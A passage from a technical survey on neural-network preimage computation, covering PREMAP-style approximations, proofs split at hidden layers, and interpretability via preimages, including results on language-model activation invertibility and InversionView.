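2. Cut this region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by fixing one neuron as on or off.
3. Recompute the bounds in each part, and adjust $\alpha$ to make an inner polytope larger or an outer one smaller.

The regions don't overlap, so the result is a union of disjoint polytopes. It is a valid approximation whenever the program stops.

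On the small network, a single split on $p$ raises the inner approximation's coverage of the preimage from 0.2% to 84%, with one polytope in each half. In the half where $p$ is off, $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 0.1(x_1 + x_2)$, so the network predicts class 2 everywhere except at the origin. In the other half, $p = x_1 - x_2$, and the lower bound becomes $\tfrac{1}{7}(-3.7x_1 + 6.3x_2 - 1.2)$. Splitting this second half again on $v_1$ makes the inner approximation exact.

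A verifier chooses its cuts to improve the bound at the worst point, but PREMAP needs cuts that improve the volume. To choose which input to cut, it tries cutting each one and scores the resulting polytopes on the samples. Early on, an inner polytope is often empty, so counting only the samples inside would give every cut a score of zero. The score therefore also reflects how close the samples outside are to being inside, which halved the average time for inner approximations on the control tasks. When cutting on a neuron, PREMAP chooses the one that divides the samples most evenly.

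Splitting an input's range can stabilise many neurons at once. On a cart-pole task, PREMAP reached its target with 3 polytopes when it split on inputs, compared with 106 when it split on neurons. With 784 inputs, however, trying every input split takes too much memory, so Zhang and colleagues split on neurons instead.

Splitting on a neuron in a deeper layer needs care because the boundary between its "on" and "off" regions bends. Zhang and colleagues separate the two regions with a plane, given by a linear function that lies between the neuron's lower and upper bounds. This keeps the polytopes disjoint, but between the plane and the true boundary the neuron may have the opposite sign to the one assumed, and a bound that assumes it is off does not hold there. A safe inner approximation would require the neuron's upper bound to be at most zero on the "off" side and its lower bound to be at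 least zero on the "on" side, which would leave a strip between them uncovered.

### Coverage

Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy by the coverage ratio. For an approximation $T$ of the preimage of $Y$ within the region $X$, it is

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(T)}{\mathrm{vol}(f^{-1}(Y) \cap X)}.$$

The ratio is at most 1 for an inner approximation and at least 1 for an outer one. The table gives results for inner approximations, with averages in the first four rows. The exact method is Matoba and Fleuret's.

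| Task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Method | Coverage | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 neurons in total | exact | 1 | 13 | 3,175 s |
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 neurons in total | PREMAP | 0.945 | 4 | 1.1 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 4, one held fixed | 21 neurons | exact | 1 | 131 | 6,363 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 4, one held fixed | 21 neurons | PREMAP | 0.908 | 15 | 10.8 s |
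| Cart-pole, largest region | 4 | 2 × 64 | PREMAP | 0.755 | 66 | 31 s |
| Formation flying, largest region | 8 | 2 × 256 | PREMAP | 0.750 | 677 | 590 s |
| MNIST, every pixel within 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | PREMAP | 0.751 | 563 | 366 s |
| MNIST, central 4 × 4 patch | 784, 16 vary | 6 × 100 | PREMAP | 0.427 | 678 | 514 s |

Giving up 5–10% of the volume on the two smallest tasks made the computation hundreds to thousands of times faster. In the MNIST rows, letting the pixels in a patch take any value from black to white leaves many more neurons unstable than changing all 784 pixels by 0.09, so the number of inputs is not the main difficulty. Outer approximations were generally easier. For example, the formation-flying task reached a ratio of 1.24 in 42 seconds with 43 polytopes.

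How PREMAP compares with a newer version of INVPROP depends on the target accuracy. For the formation-flying network, PREMAP covered 76.5% of the preimage in 13 seconds, while INVPROP covered 44.1% in six minutes. For an outer approximation of the cart-pole preimage, PREMAP stopped at a ratio of 1.24 after 6 seconds, while INVPROP took 225 seconds but reached a tighter ratio of 1.12.

Coverage is an average over the region, so a ratio of 0.9 can still leave out every input an engineer cares about. It is also estimated from samples. On one MNIST query that α,β-CROWN could not settle within the time limit, PREMAP returned two polytopes with an estimated coverage of 100%. This does not prove robustness, because the samples could have missed a small uncovered area that contains a counterexample.

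### Proving what share of inputs satisfies a property

An inner approximation can also prove that the network gives an acceptable output on at least a share $p$ of the region, which Zhang and colleagues call a quantitative property. Every point in the polytopes satisfies the output condition and the polytopes are disjoint, so the sum of their volumes is a lower bound on the volume where the condition holds. After the first split, the inner approximation proves that the small network predicts class 2 on at least 55.9% of the unit square. The outer approximation gives an upper bound of 88.5%, and the true share is 66.7%.

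In a vertical collision-avoidance scenario, PREMAP found in 5.6 seconds that the network gave the correct advice, "clear of conflict", on at least 90.8% of the input region. For a lunar-lander controller, PREMAP took 429 seconds to reach the preset threshold of 90.0%.

Their soundness proof assumes exact volumes, but the algorithm as printed estimates them by sampling. A result of 90.0% against a threshold of 90% could therefore be wrong by chance. With 10,000 independent samples, the standard error of an estimate near 90% is 0.3 percentage points. An engineer who needs a proof should compute the volumes exactly, which is feasible in three or four dimensions but not in hundreds. Otherwise, the engineer should report the result with a confidence level.

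### Convolutional networks

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extended PREMAP to convolutional networks in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. The first layer of their convolutional network alone has 28,800 activations, so the choice of which neuron to split matters a great deal. Their version, PREMAP2, prioritises neurons whose relaxation adds the most error to the output, instead of those that divide the samples evenly. After each split, it also tightens the ranges in earlier and later layers. When they switched these features off one at a time, the choice of neuron made the biggest difference, while the extra tightening had little overall effect because it also took time.

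PREMAP2 also draws new samples as the regions shrink. The original program draws one large set at the start, and after ten even splits only about a thousandth of it remains in each region. PREMAP2 instead starts from a point inside a region, picks a random direction, and moves to a random point along that line within the region's linear bounds. It then discards any point where a neuron has the wrong sign.

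The main test used three-channel colour images of traffic signs, each 32 × 32 pixels. A rectangular patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours, so 27 to 108 input values varied. The table shows the share of cases in which each method reached its target ratio within ten minutes. The target was 0.9 for inner approximations and 1.1 for outer ones. ProbSpec, another 2025 method, splits only on inputs.

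| Network | Approximation | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 × 300 | inner | 50% | 85% | 29% |
| Convolutional | inner | 36% | 70% | 13% |
| Fully connected, 3 × 300 | outer | 86% | 94% | 85% |
| Convolutional | outer | 89% | 94% | 89% |

The outer approximations look easy because most patches rarely change the label. The region of possible patches is then already within 10% of the preimage, so no splitting is needed. Among the convolutional cases where at least one method had to split, PREMAP2 finished half of the outer approximations and the other two methods finished none.

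On control tasks, the choice between input and neuron splits still matters more than the choice between PREMAP and PREMAP2. With neuron splits, PREMAP2 covered 46.5% of the formation-flying preimage in ten minutes, while PREMAP covered none of it. With input splits, the original PREMAP had covered 75% of the same preimage in about three minutes, though on different hardware.

Björklund and colleagues also add confidence intervals for the estimated volumes. They resample the points at each split many times and record how much the estimates vary. With 2,000 samples per region, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

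Even with these intervals, we still need to compare the final numbers with the claim. In a fairness test, Björklund and colleagues bounded the share of women and men whom a small network predicts to have a high income. They conclude that the network always violates their parity threshold, which they describe as a difference of 0.15. But their average upper bound for women is 0.532 and their average lower bound for men is 0.669, a difference of only 0.137.

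Even these larger experiments cover changes to one image at a time, and none computes the set of all images that a network labels as a stop sign. Tighter relaxations could extend the range further. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes bounding some neurons jointly, which can keep relationships between them that are lost when each neuron has its own pair of lines.

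### What remains at the hidden layers

These methods go backwards layer by layer, but what they pass along is a row of coefficients for each inequality, not a set. They are therefore less modular than the exact method or interpolation. The coefficients do define a half-space at every hidden layer, but it comes with conditions. In the small network, the lower bound passed through the first hidden layer as $\tfrac{1}{7}(-5p + 1.3q - 1.2)$, so class 2 wins whenever

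$$13q > 50p + 12.$$

This holds only while $s_1$ and $s_2$ stay within the ranges we computed from the unit square. The point $(p, q) = (2, 9)$ satisfies the inequality, but the network outputs a tie there because $s_1 = -0.8$ is outside its range. The exact condition, $q > 5p$, applies to all non-negative $p$ and $q$.

We could still reuse the inequality after replacing the first layer if we check the ranges again. The replacement from an earlier section, $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1.5x_2)$, passes this check on the unit square. But after hundreds of splits, each region has its own coefficients and ranges, and PREMAP returns only the polytopes in the input space.

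INVPROP's ranges for hidden neurons look more like stored conditions, since every input in the domain that reaches the target must produce activations within those ranges. But the ranges depend on the early layers as well as the later ones, so they become invalid when either part changes. To get a condition that depends only on the later layers, an analyst can cut the network at the hidden layer and treat the activations there as the input, bounded by a box large enough to contain the activations any early layers might produce.

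### Checking a computed preimage

Random sampling is a fast first test. Every point drawn from an inner approximation should produce an output in the target set, and every input whose output is in the target set should lie in the outer approximation. A single failure means there is an error in the program or the bounds. Passing is weaker evidence, because if an error affects one millionth of the volume, 10,000 random samples have about a 1% chance of finding it. Points near the polytopes' faces are more likely to fail, and a gradient search inside each polytope for the smallest value of $g$ is a stronger test than random sampling. Coverage estimates should use fresh samples, because the program adjusted its polytopes to fit the old ones.

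Only the bounds prove containment. We can check them independently by running a whole-network verifier on each polytope of an inner approximation to check whether any input in it maps to an output outside the target. For the formation-flying controller, this would take 677 queries. The verifier should not share its bounding code with the preimage tool, or the same mistake could go unnoticed in both.

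The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. In the one-neuron example, a program using 32-bit numbers might store the boundary as 0.49999997 instead of 0.5, which would admit inputs whose true output is slightly negative. One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Another is to compute a limit $\varepsilon$ on the accumulated error and require the lower bound to be at least $\varepsilon$ instead of 0. A third is to repeat the final pass, including the calculation of the ranges, in rational arithmetic. The repeated pass can reuse the $\alpha$ values from the fast computation, because any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid.

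The deployed network rounds its numbers too. If its outputs can differ from the exact ones by up to $\delta$, we should shrink the target set by $\delta$ before computing an inner approximation, and enlarge it by $\delta$ before computing an outer one.

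## Splitting a proof at a hidden layer

An engineer doesn't need most of the preimage to prove a single property. Suppose every input in a set $A$ should give an output in a set $B$. The engineer can look for a condition $s$ on one hidden layer and prove two smaller statements: every input in $A$ produces activations that satisfy $s$, and all activations that satisfy $s$ lead to outputs in $B$. The first statement involves only the layers up to the chosen one, and the second involves only the layers after it.

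If $g$ stands for the early layers and $h$ for the late ones, the proof works when

$$g(A) \subseteq s \subseteq h^{-1}(B).$$

The condition $s$ is therefore an under-approximation of the hidden preimage of $B$, and it only has to include the image of $A$. If the hidden-layer values of some inputs in $A$ don't satisfy $s$, the engineer can prove the property for those inputs separately and still use $s$ for the rest.

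### Two cuts in the small network

For the box $1 \le x_1 \le 2$, $-2 \le x_2 \le 0.25$ from the first section, let $B$ be the set of outputs where class 1 wins outright, and let $s$ be the pattern with $v_1$ on and $v_2$ off. Under $s$, $v_1 > 0$ and $v_2 = 0$, so $y_1 - y_2 = 2(v_1 - v_2) = 2v_1 > 0$, which proves the late half. The exact hidden preimage of $B$, $v_1 > v_2$, adds only activations that no input produces.

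For the early half, we have to show that the input to $v_1$ is positive on the whole box and the input to $v_2$ is never positive. This is the same calculation as in the whole-network proof, including the split on $q$, so cutting at the last hidden layer saves almost no work.

We can also split the proof one layer earlier, using the pattern with $p$ on and $q$ off, which we already know is sufficient for class 1. But $q$ is off only when $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, which covers two ninths of the box. On the other seven ninths, $p$ and $q$ are both on, and the original proof's case for $q$ on shows that the output is class 1 there too. The remaining inputs were easy to handle here because they all had the same activation pattern in the first layer.

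### Learning patterns with decision trees

To find $s$ in a larger network, Gopinath and colleagues look for layer patterns, which require some neurons of one layer to be on or off and leave the others free. They run the network on many inputs, record which neurons in the layer are on, and train a decision tree to predict the output class from this record. Each path from the tree's root to a leaf is a candidate pattern. They discard any pattern that some training input contradicts, sort the others by support (the number of training inputs that satisfy them), and try to prove them with a solver.

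They illustrate the method on the small network with five inputs:

| Input | $p$ | $q$ | Does class 1 win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, -1)$ | on | off | yes |
| $(1, 0)$ | on | on | yes |
| $(0, 1)$ | off | on | no |
| $(4, 3)$ | on | on | no |
| $(1, -1)$ | on | off | yes |

Their tree gives the pattern "$p$ on, $q$ off". The shorter pattern "$q$ off" fits the same five inputs but is wrong, because at $(-1, 0)$ every neuron is off and the classes tie. A solver would find such a counterexample, and the method would then strengthen the pattern by fixing every neuron in the layer that has the same status for all the supporting inputs. Both inputs with $q$ off have $p$ on, so this step gives "$p$ on, $q$ off", which is correct. If the strengthened pattern had failed, the method would have fixed the whole layer to match a single input, and given up if that failed too.

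For one ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues used 384,221 labelled inputs and extracted 25 patterns in about four and a half minutes. One pattern at layer 5, for the advisory "clear of conflict", had a support of 109,417 inputs. After strengthening this pattern twice, they proved a version of it within five minutes.

They also tried rules that fix the neurons in the earlier layers too, so that each rule describes a convex region of inputs. Proving 3,600 of these rules took about 60 hours of solver time, an average of one minute each, and together the rules covered only 5,532 of the training inputs. Grouping inputs at a hidden layer can therefore save a great deal of work.

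### Three collision-avoidance proofs

Gopinath and colleagues then used the layer 5 pattern to prove three properties of this network, each requiring "clear of conflict" throughout a region. In the first, the intruder is far away on one side and flies in nearly the opposite direction. In the second, the intruder's heading is similar, but the region covers both sides, shorter distances and a much wider range of speeds. The third allows any direction, but the intruder is distant and slow and the aircraft itself is fast.

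| Property | Training inputs in the region that fit the pattern | Direct proof with Reluplex | Split proof: part covered by the pattern | Split proof: longest job for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 min | 7 min | none needed |
| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | timeout at 12 h | 1 h | 2 h 10 min |
| 3 | 256 of 441 | about 5 h | 6 min | 1 h 30 min |

Only the first proof has the simple two-part form. The original pattern did not guarantee the right advisory, so it was strengthened to fix the on/off states of 48 of the 50 neurons in layer 5. Reluplex then took 5 minutes to prove that the pattern implies "clear of conflict", and 2 minutes to prove that every input in the region satisfies the pattern. The second step is a smaller problem than the original one because the solver has to consider only the 200 ReLUs in the first four layers to determine which neurons in layer 5 are on.

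Each neuron added to strengthen the pattern makes the late half easier to prove, because it leaves fewer activations to consider, but it also adds a condition to prove in the early half. With 48 neurons fixed, the early half is false if any input in $A$ switches even one of them.

For the other two properties, no pattern covered every training input in the region. Gopinath and colleagues took the inputs that did fit the layer 5 pattern and recorded their activation patterns up to that layer. For each distinct set of activations, they used Reluplex to prove the advisory for all inputs in the region that shared it. They then computed a box inside each proved area, divided the rest of the region into parts and checked the parts in parallel. They therefore used the hidden layer to divide the inputs into cases, and the solver proved the output property directly in each case. This is a useful way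 to organise a proof, but it supports the idea of reusable conditions between modules less than the first property does.

### How much work the split proofs took

The 7 minutes for the first property cover the whole final proof but not the time spent learning the patterns. With that time included, the total is about 11 and a half minutes, still well below 31.

The times for the other two properties are harder to compare, because the running time of the longest parallel job measures how long one would wait with enough processors, not the total computation. Gopinath and colleagues used an eight-core server and reported neither the number of jobs for the remaining inputs nor their total running time, so we can only work out a range. If no job had to wait for a free core, the third proof took between 1.6 and 12.8 core-hours (one core-hour is one core working for an hour). The direct proof took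 5 hours, so the split may have used more computation. For the second property, the same assumption gives between about 3 and 25 core-hours, and the total could be higher if some jobs had to queue. The split did produce a proof of this property, whereas the direct attempt with Reluplex alone had not finished after 12 hours.

These are comparisons with a solver from 2017. Property 2 on this network is one of the ACAS Xu queries in the annual competition, and three of the 2026 tools that Ladner and colleagues tested solved every one of those queries in under two minutes. The other two properties closely resemble competition queries, so these tools would probably solve them quickly too. A modern solver would also speed up both halves of a split proof, but splitting can save little time when the direct proof takes only seconds.

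### Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool for this method that automatically extracts the patterns and sends them to the solver Marabou. The 2019 prototype required users to edit code and call the solver by hand. The tool's rules can also compare a neuron's value with a learned threshold instead of only checking whether the neuron is on. The paper repeats the argument for splitting proofs but reports no new timings for it.

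Prophecy proves a narrower claim than the rule it has learned. It first finds the training inputs that satisfy the rule, then limits the network's inputs and the layer's activations to the smallest boxes containing those inputs and their activations. If the proof fails, it fixes the layer's activations to those of one training input, and if that fails too, it fixes the input itself. The last step always succeeds, but it proves no more than running the network once would. An engineer who wants to use a Prophecy rule in a split proof therefore has to show that $A$ stays inside the boxes from the successful attempt, not just that $A$ satisfies the rule.

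In a convolutional network for handwritten digits, a rule for the digit 5 covered 80.86% of the training images that the network correctly labelled as 5, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2 covered only 15.66% of the training images correctly labelled as 2. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine wrong labels and timed out on the other three.

The fast proof shows little, because most of the rule for 5 restates the conclusion. The rule applies to a layer with ten neurons, which appear to be the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the scores for eight other digits to stay below that value. The rule for 2 applies to the preceding 32-neuron layer, so its proof shows more.

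The researchers also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 263,168 activations per image from one layer. They learned rules that predict whether CLIP will tell a car from a truck correctly. One rule for correct answers was right on every training image it covered, but on only 67% of the test images it covered. They did not try to prove these rules, and the drop in accuracy suggests that a proof of this rule as learned would fail.

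### Building the condition from the inputs

Layer patterns are derived from the desired output, so some inputs in $A$ may not satisfy them. One can instead start from $A$ and choose an $s$ that contains every activation $A$ can produce. This leaves no inputs to handle separately, but $s$ may be too large to imply $B$.

Duong, Shriver and colleagues take this approach in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their program, CoVeNN, cuts a network into a few parts and sets a range for each neuron at each cut. In their example with two neurons, an ordinary verifier first proves the ranges $[-5, 5]$ and $[-10, 10]$, which are too wide to prove the property. Searching for extreme activations gives $[-2, 2]$ and $[-4, 4]$, which are probably too narrow to hold for all inputs. CoVeNN therefore tries ranges in between,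 $[-3, 3]$ and $[-5, 5]$. The verifier can't prove these, but the bounds it computes show how far to widen them. The widened ranges, $[-4, 4]$ and $[-7, 7]$, are proved and are narrow enough to prove the property on the late layers.

The CoVeNN evaluation used seven networks, with 20 robustness properties each. Three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to reproduce their input, and four were residual image classifiers. The table shows how many properties NeuralSAT, a whole-network verifier, proved on its own and how many CoVeNN proved when it used NeuralSAT for each part.

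| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parts | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refined ranges | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
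| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The totals are 95 properties for CoVeNN and 14 for NeuralSAT. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, they are 59 and 11. These totals are much stronger evidence for splitting proofs than the collision-avoidance results, because the networks were large and the baselines were recent.

CoVeNN's advantage comes mainly from using less memory. The whole-network verifiers often needed more than the graphics card's 24 gigabytes, while CoVeNN only had to hold one part of the network at a time. The residual network with 6 blocks fits in memory whole, so CoVeNN did not split it and proved the same number of properties. A card with more memory would presumably narrow the gap. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would, and that it did not support one type of layer in the autoencoders. CoVeNN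 can only prove a property or stop without an answer, so finding counterexamples requires other tools.

A hidden condition that implies $B$ is reusable, and *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a template. In practice it is a box, with one range per neuron. The verifier computes ranges for a new query up to the template's layer, and if they all lie inside the template, it can stop there. Suppose building the template takes time $t$, each comparison takes $m$, and a successful comparison saves time $c$ in the late layers. If a share $r$ of $N$ queries fit the template, reusing it saves time when

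$$N(rc - m) > t.$$

A template near the output may fit many queries, but $c$ is then small because few layers remain.

### Splitting by activation path

A verifier can also split a proof by complete activation patterns instead of at one layer. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues translate a network into an ordinary program in which each ReLU is an "if" statement. They then use dynamic symbolic execution, a technique from software testing, to list the paths that some input can follow. After each layer, a solver discards the paths that have become impossible. The network is affine along each remaining path, so checking a property there is easy.

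On a network with 38 ReLUs, listing the paths took 15 hours, and checking one property on all of them took 5 minutes and 25 seconds. On the whole network, the general-purpose solver MathSAT needed 43 minutes, and Z3, another general-purpose solver, needed more than five days. The list of paths does not depend on the output property, so it can be reused for other properties. If every property took as long as this one, the method would take less total time than MathSAT from the 24th property onward.

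That comparison somewhat favours path enumeration. The server had 72 processors and the researchers found parallel enumeration fastest, so the 15 hours may represent far more processor time. They also didn't compare their method with a solver built for neural networks. They describe their implementation as very unoptimized, but the number of paths can still grow exponentially, and 38 ReLUs is about an eighth of the number in an ACAS Xu network.

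### Conditions that relate two layers

A condition on hidden activations alone can't express a property whose bound depends on the input. For example, no fixed bound on a hidden value $h$ is enough to prove $y \le 6x$ for every positive input $x$. But if we show that $h \le 2x$ for the early layers and $y \le 3h$ for the late ones, then $y \le 6x$ follows.

In *Modular Verification of Neural Networks*, Kern and Teuber at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) offered a student project on finding pairs of conditions like these. One condition would relate the input to a hidden layer, the other would relate that layer to the output, and together they would imply the property. A longer description, KIT's *PdF*, explains that people can hardly write such conditions by hand because they can't interpret the activations, and suggests learning candidates from samples. The project does not seem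 to have led to a published result.

Teuber later co-wrote the 2026 paper on Vehicle, which keeps the network whole and splits the system around it. One of its examples is a car in a crosswind. To prove that the car never leaves the road, the engineer needs only one fact about the network. If the current and previous sensor readings $x_0$ and $x_1$ are at most 3.25 in absolute value, the steering output $u$ must satisfy

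$$|u + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25.$$

A solver proves this inequality for the complete network, and a proof assistant uses it to derive the safety of the car. The engineer can work out the inequality from the physics because sensor readings and steering have known meanings. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* argues that the inside of a network "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". That is a good reason not to expect people to write hidden conditions themselves, but it doesn't rule out the methods above, since a solver can check a layer pattern or a list of ranges even if it means nothing to a person. The two kinds of proof can also be combined. If the steering network were too large for the solver, one could prove the inequality by cutting the network at a hidden layer.

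### Where to cut, and how a cut fails

Gopinath and colleagues learned patterns at every layer and chose the layer whose pattern covered the most training inputs in $A$. CoVeNN chooses its cuts based on the network's structure. It gives priority to boundaries between layers, places where few values cross the cut, later positions, and parts as large as the verifier can handle. In a residual network, a cut through the middle of a block has to carry the block's input as well as its partial result, so a narrow cut usually falls between blocks.

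A pattern may cover too few inputs. This is more likely at an early layer, where inputs of the same class can still have very different activations. The first-layer pattern that covered two ninths of the box is an example. Running samples from $A$ through the network reveals a pattern with poor coverage before any solver starts. Good coverage of the samples is less conclusive, because the samples may be concentrated in one part of $A$.

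Proving the property for inputs outside the pattern may also be as hard as the original problem. In the third collision-avoidance proof, the pattern covered 58% of the training inputs in the region. The solver finished the covered cases in 6 minutes, but the longest job on the rest took 15 times as long. Patterns tend to capture typical inputs and leave out those near a decision boundary, where proofs are hardest.

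A cut too close to the output has the opposite problem. The pattern covers nearly everything, but only by restating the property, and the early half is almost the whole network. Gopinath and colleagues warn that such a pattern may group together all the inputs with the desired output, so the analyst learns nothing new from it. The layer 5 cut in the first collision-avoidance proof had only one hidden layer after it, but it still removed a third of the ReLUs from the early half.

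## Reading a network from its preimages

Besides proving properties, people compute preimages to find out what a network has learned. This works well when the network has one or two inputs, and gets much harder with more.

### A network trained on a parabola

Forets and Schilling trained a small network to compute $x^2/20$ from 100 samples with $x$ between $-20$ and 20. The network has one input, one output and two hidden layers of three neurons. The training outputs lie between 0 and 20, so the data don't show which inputs would make the network output, for example, values from 100 to 105. Computing the preimage of that interval gives those inputs without a search.

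| Output $y$ | Inputs where the network gives it | Inputs where $x^2/20$ gives it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 \le y \le 105$ | $[-80.88, -77.35]$ and $[68.46, 71.48]$ | $[-45.83, -44.72]$ and $[44.72, 45.83]$ |
| $y \le 0$ | none | $x = 0$ |

The network reaches 100 much further out than the parabola does, and at different distances on the two sides, so it has not learned the symmetry. This happens because the parabola keeps getting steeper, while the network continues in two straight lines with different slopes. Based on the printed weights, which have two decimals, the last bend on the right is at about $x = 13.2$, and the output after it is roughly $1.65x - 13.6$. On the left, the last bend is at about $x = -10.7$, and the output beyond it is roughly $-1.41x - 9.6$. Every ReLU network with one input ends in straight lines, so poor extrapolation was to be expected, but the preimage also gives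 the exact points where the output reaches 100.

The empty preimage in the second row proves that the output isn't negative for any real input. We can also see this by hand, because the last layer adds 0.33 to positive multiples of ReLU outputs. The output is therefore at least 0.33, which makes it slightly wrong near $x = 0$. With the printed weights, the third neuron of the second hidden layer also has an empty preimage for "on". Its weights are all negative and its constant is zero, so it always outputs zero.

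Forets and Schilling acknowledge that they could have learned much the same from forward computation within the training range. With a single input, a plot from $-100$ to 100 would also have shown the two intervals. With several inputs, plotting no longer works and preimages are more useful, but they also have more pieces.

### What a layer discards

We can also compute the preimage of a single activation vector, which is the set of all inputs that produce it. The later layers receive the same values for all these inputs, so the network has discarded the differences between them. Earlier researchers had used optimisation to reconstruct a single image from its activations. *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* (Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues, 2017) gave a procedure for computing the complete set from the weights, and described it as a piecewise-linear surface in the input space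 that can have several branches.

For one ReLU layer, this set is the solution set of the equations and inequalities that Lei and colleagues used to invert generators. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) worked out when the solution set is a single point, a bounded polytope or unbounded. If we change the input in a direction that affects none of the active neurons, the activations stay the same until some inactive neuron turns on. The set is bounded exactly when this eventually happens in every such direction.

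For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and all its neurons are inactive. Two neurons that require $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ leave an unbounded quarter of the plane. A third that requires $x_1 + x_2 \ge -1$ reduces this region to a triangle. In general, bounding the set takes at least one more inactive neuron than there are free directions.

Behrmann and colleagues tested this on a network for handwritten digits with 784 input pixels and 3,500 neurons in its first layer. The preimage was unbounded for every test image that activated fewer than 723 of these neurons. For images that activated 784 or more, they could assume that no other input produced the same activations. Between these counts, some preimages were bounded and others were not.

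In the most striking example, an image of a 3 was altered into a 6 and into a 4 without changing any activations in the network's first layer, which has only 100 neurons. The later layers receive the same numbers for all three images, so the network must classify them identically. Keeping the activations fixed imposes at most 100 equations on the 784 pixels, which leaves at least 684 independent directions in which the image can change, as long as no inactive neuron turns on.

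Replacing ReLUs with leaky ReLUs removes exact collisions like these, but a large change in a negative input still changes the output only slightly. Behrmann and colleagues point out that such activation functions replace exact invariance with near-invariance. A layer can then have single-point preimages and still discard almost everything about its input, so exact preimages of single activations can be misleading.

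### When the exact preimage is one prompt

Language models are an extreme case of this. Most are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between positions in a text and small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position. The exact preimage of such an activation vector is therefore a single prompt.

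The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. If the activation functions are real-analytic (locally equal to their power series), so is this distance. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The proof constructs one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the set where the distance is zero with probability 1, and gradient descent steps don't move them into it.

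The theorem does not cover ReLUs, which are not analytic, or models with coarsely rounded weights. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions, although the proof assumes plain gradient descent and developers usually train language models with Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes. The experiments don't depend on that assumption. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. Given the activations at every position of a layer, their algorithm also recovers the prompt one word piece at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the recorded activation.

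This is a problem for privacy, since anyone who obtains the activations can recover the text. But "this activation came from this prompt" is useless as an explanation, because it doesn't identify which aspects of the prompt the model goes on to use. Preimages of broader sets of outputs also remain large despite this result. For example, an enormous number of prompts make "Paris" the model's most likely next word.

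### Sampling inputs with nearly the same activation

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore look for inputs that give almost the same activation. For an activation $z$, a distance $D$ and a threshold $\epsilon$, they define

$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}.$$

This is an ordinary preimage whose target set is a small region around $z$. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so listing the set is usually impossible, and InversionView samples from it instead:

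1. Run the model on many inputs and record the activations.
2. Train a second model, the decoder, to reproduce an input from its activation.
3. Give the decoder the activation of interest and generate texts, with extra noise and randomness to make them more varied.
4. Run each text through the original model and measure how close its activation is to $z$.

One case study uses a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Its inputs look like `vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8`. The model has to predict the last character, which is the number of times the letter after the bar occurs before the bar. It was right on 99.53% of the test inputs. Huang and colleagues examined an input with three copies of the letter "g".

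At the position of the target letter, just before the first layer's feed-forward network, all the samples within the threshold had "g" as their target letter, but the counts were not yet clearly separated, and some inputs with four copies were closer than one with three. After the feed-forward network, only inputs with three copies remained within the threshold. One layer later, at the colon, the count was still three, but the target letter could be "c" or "m". The model had copied the count forward and mostly dropped the letter, which was no longer necessary.

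They tested this account by replacing attention outputs with those from an input that differed in one character, and measuring how the prediction changed. Replacing either of the two outputs on the supposed path accounted for the whole effect. This is much better evidence than the samples alone, because it tests whether the model uses the information.

The samples can suggest what the full set has in common, but they can't prove it. Step 4 guarantees that each accepted text belongs to the set, but the decoder may never generate some kinds of text in the set. Even with fair sampling, 50 samples would miss a kind of input that makes up 1% of the set about 60% of the time. A sample can still disprove a hypothesis. For example, one accepted text with the target letter "c" is enough to disprove that the activation determines the letter. Huang and colleagues looked for gaps by listing the inputs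 in one of their case studies and by constructing counterexamples, which always fell outside the set.

"The information in an activation" also depends partly on the researchers' choice of threshold $\epsilon$. They adjust it until they can read coherent concepts from the set. With $\epsilon$ close to zero, the set may contain only the original text, and with a large enough $\epsilon$, it contains everything.

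### Activation regions as units of meaning

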